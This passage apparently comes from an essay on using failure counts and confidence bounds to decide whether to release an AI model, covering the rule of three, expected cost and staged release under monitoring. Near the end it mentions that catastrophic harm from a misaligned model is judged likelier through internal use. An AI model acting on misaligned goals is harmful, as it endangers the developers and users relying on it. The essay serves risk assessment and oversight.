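| 19 | 5% | 2,994 |
| 100 | 1% | 4,612 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6,905 |

The 1,000 clean answers are enough if a wrong release and a wrong delay are equally bad. A 95% bound treats a wrong release as 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, which may be far too strict for rude answers and far too lenient for help with weapons. Decision-makers should therefore first decide how bad a wrong release is relative to a wrong delay, then derive the confidence level from that ratio.

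If harm rises in proportion to the number of failures and the developer can afford the losses, the mean of the distribution is a better guide than the upper bound. Suppose the model will give 10 million answers and each failure costs $20. Failures would cost nothing at the observed rate of zero, $200,000 at the mean rate of about 0.1% and $600,000 at the upper bound. If the release is worth $400,000, a developer who relied on the upper bound would reject it even though its value exceeds the expected cost. The upper bound is the more sensible guide when nobody could repair or compensate for the harm.

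Whether a result falls under Anthropic's factor-of-2 threshold can depend on which figure is used. If the central estimate is just below 2 but the range plausibly extends above it, only the central estimate is under the threshold. Anthropic could have avoided this ambiguity by stating beforehand which figure would count.

### Whether strict bounds would block every release

By the rule of three, showing that a model meets a limit of one failure in a million requires about three million answers without a failure. If every powerful model fails to meet the limit, developers may change it. Thezvi expects leading laboratories to do this whenever a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless.

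The requirement is less severe if the limit depends on the harm. The 1,000 clean answers already meet a limit of 0.5%, which may be reasonable for minor failures. If failures are more serious but repairable, the developer can release the model in stages. If it accepts no more than about 30 failures per stage, an upper bound of 0.30% allows a first stage of 10,000 answers. If these are all clean, the combined 11,000 clean answers lower the bound to 0.027%, which allows a second stage of about 110,000. Staged release works only if monitoring catches the failures and later users resemble the early ones.

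Staged release doesn't help when a single failure would be catastrophic. The developer then needs stronger safeguards, tighter limits on use, or evidence beyond failure counts. Restricting a model to internal use may not be enough. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but used it heavily for its own work, and its Risk Report rates catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely through internal use than through outside use.

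Decision-makers may still choose to release a model that does not meet the limit, for example because a delay would leave a more dangerous model in use. They should record the bound, the limit, their reason and who accepted the risk. Lowering the confidence level until the model passes would conceal that they had accepted this risk.
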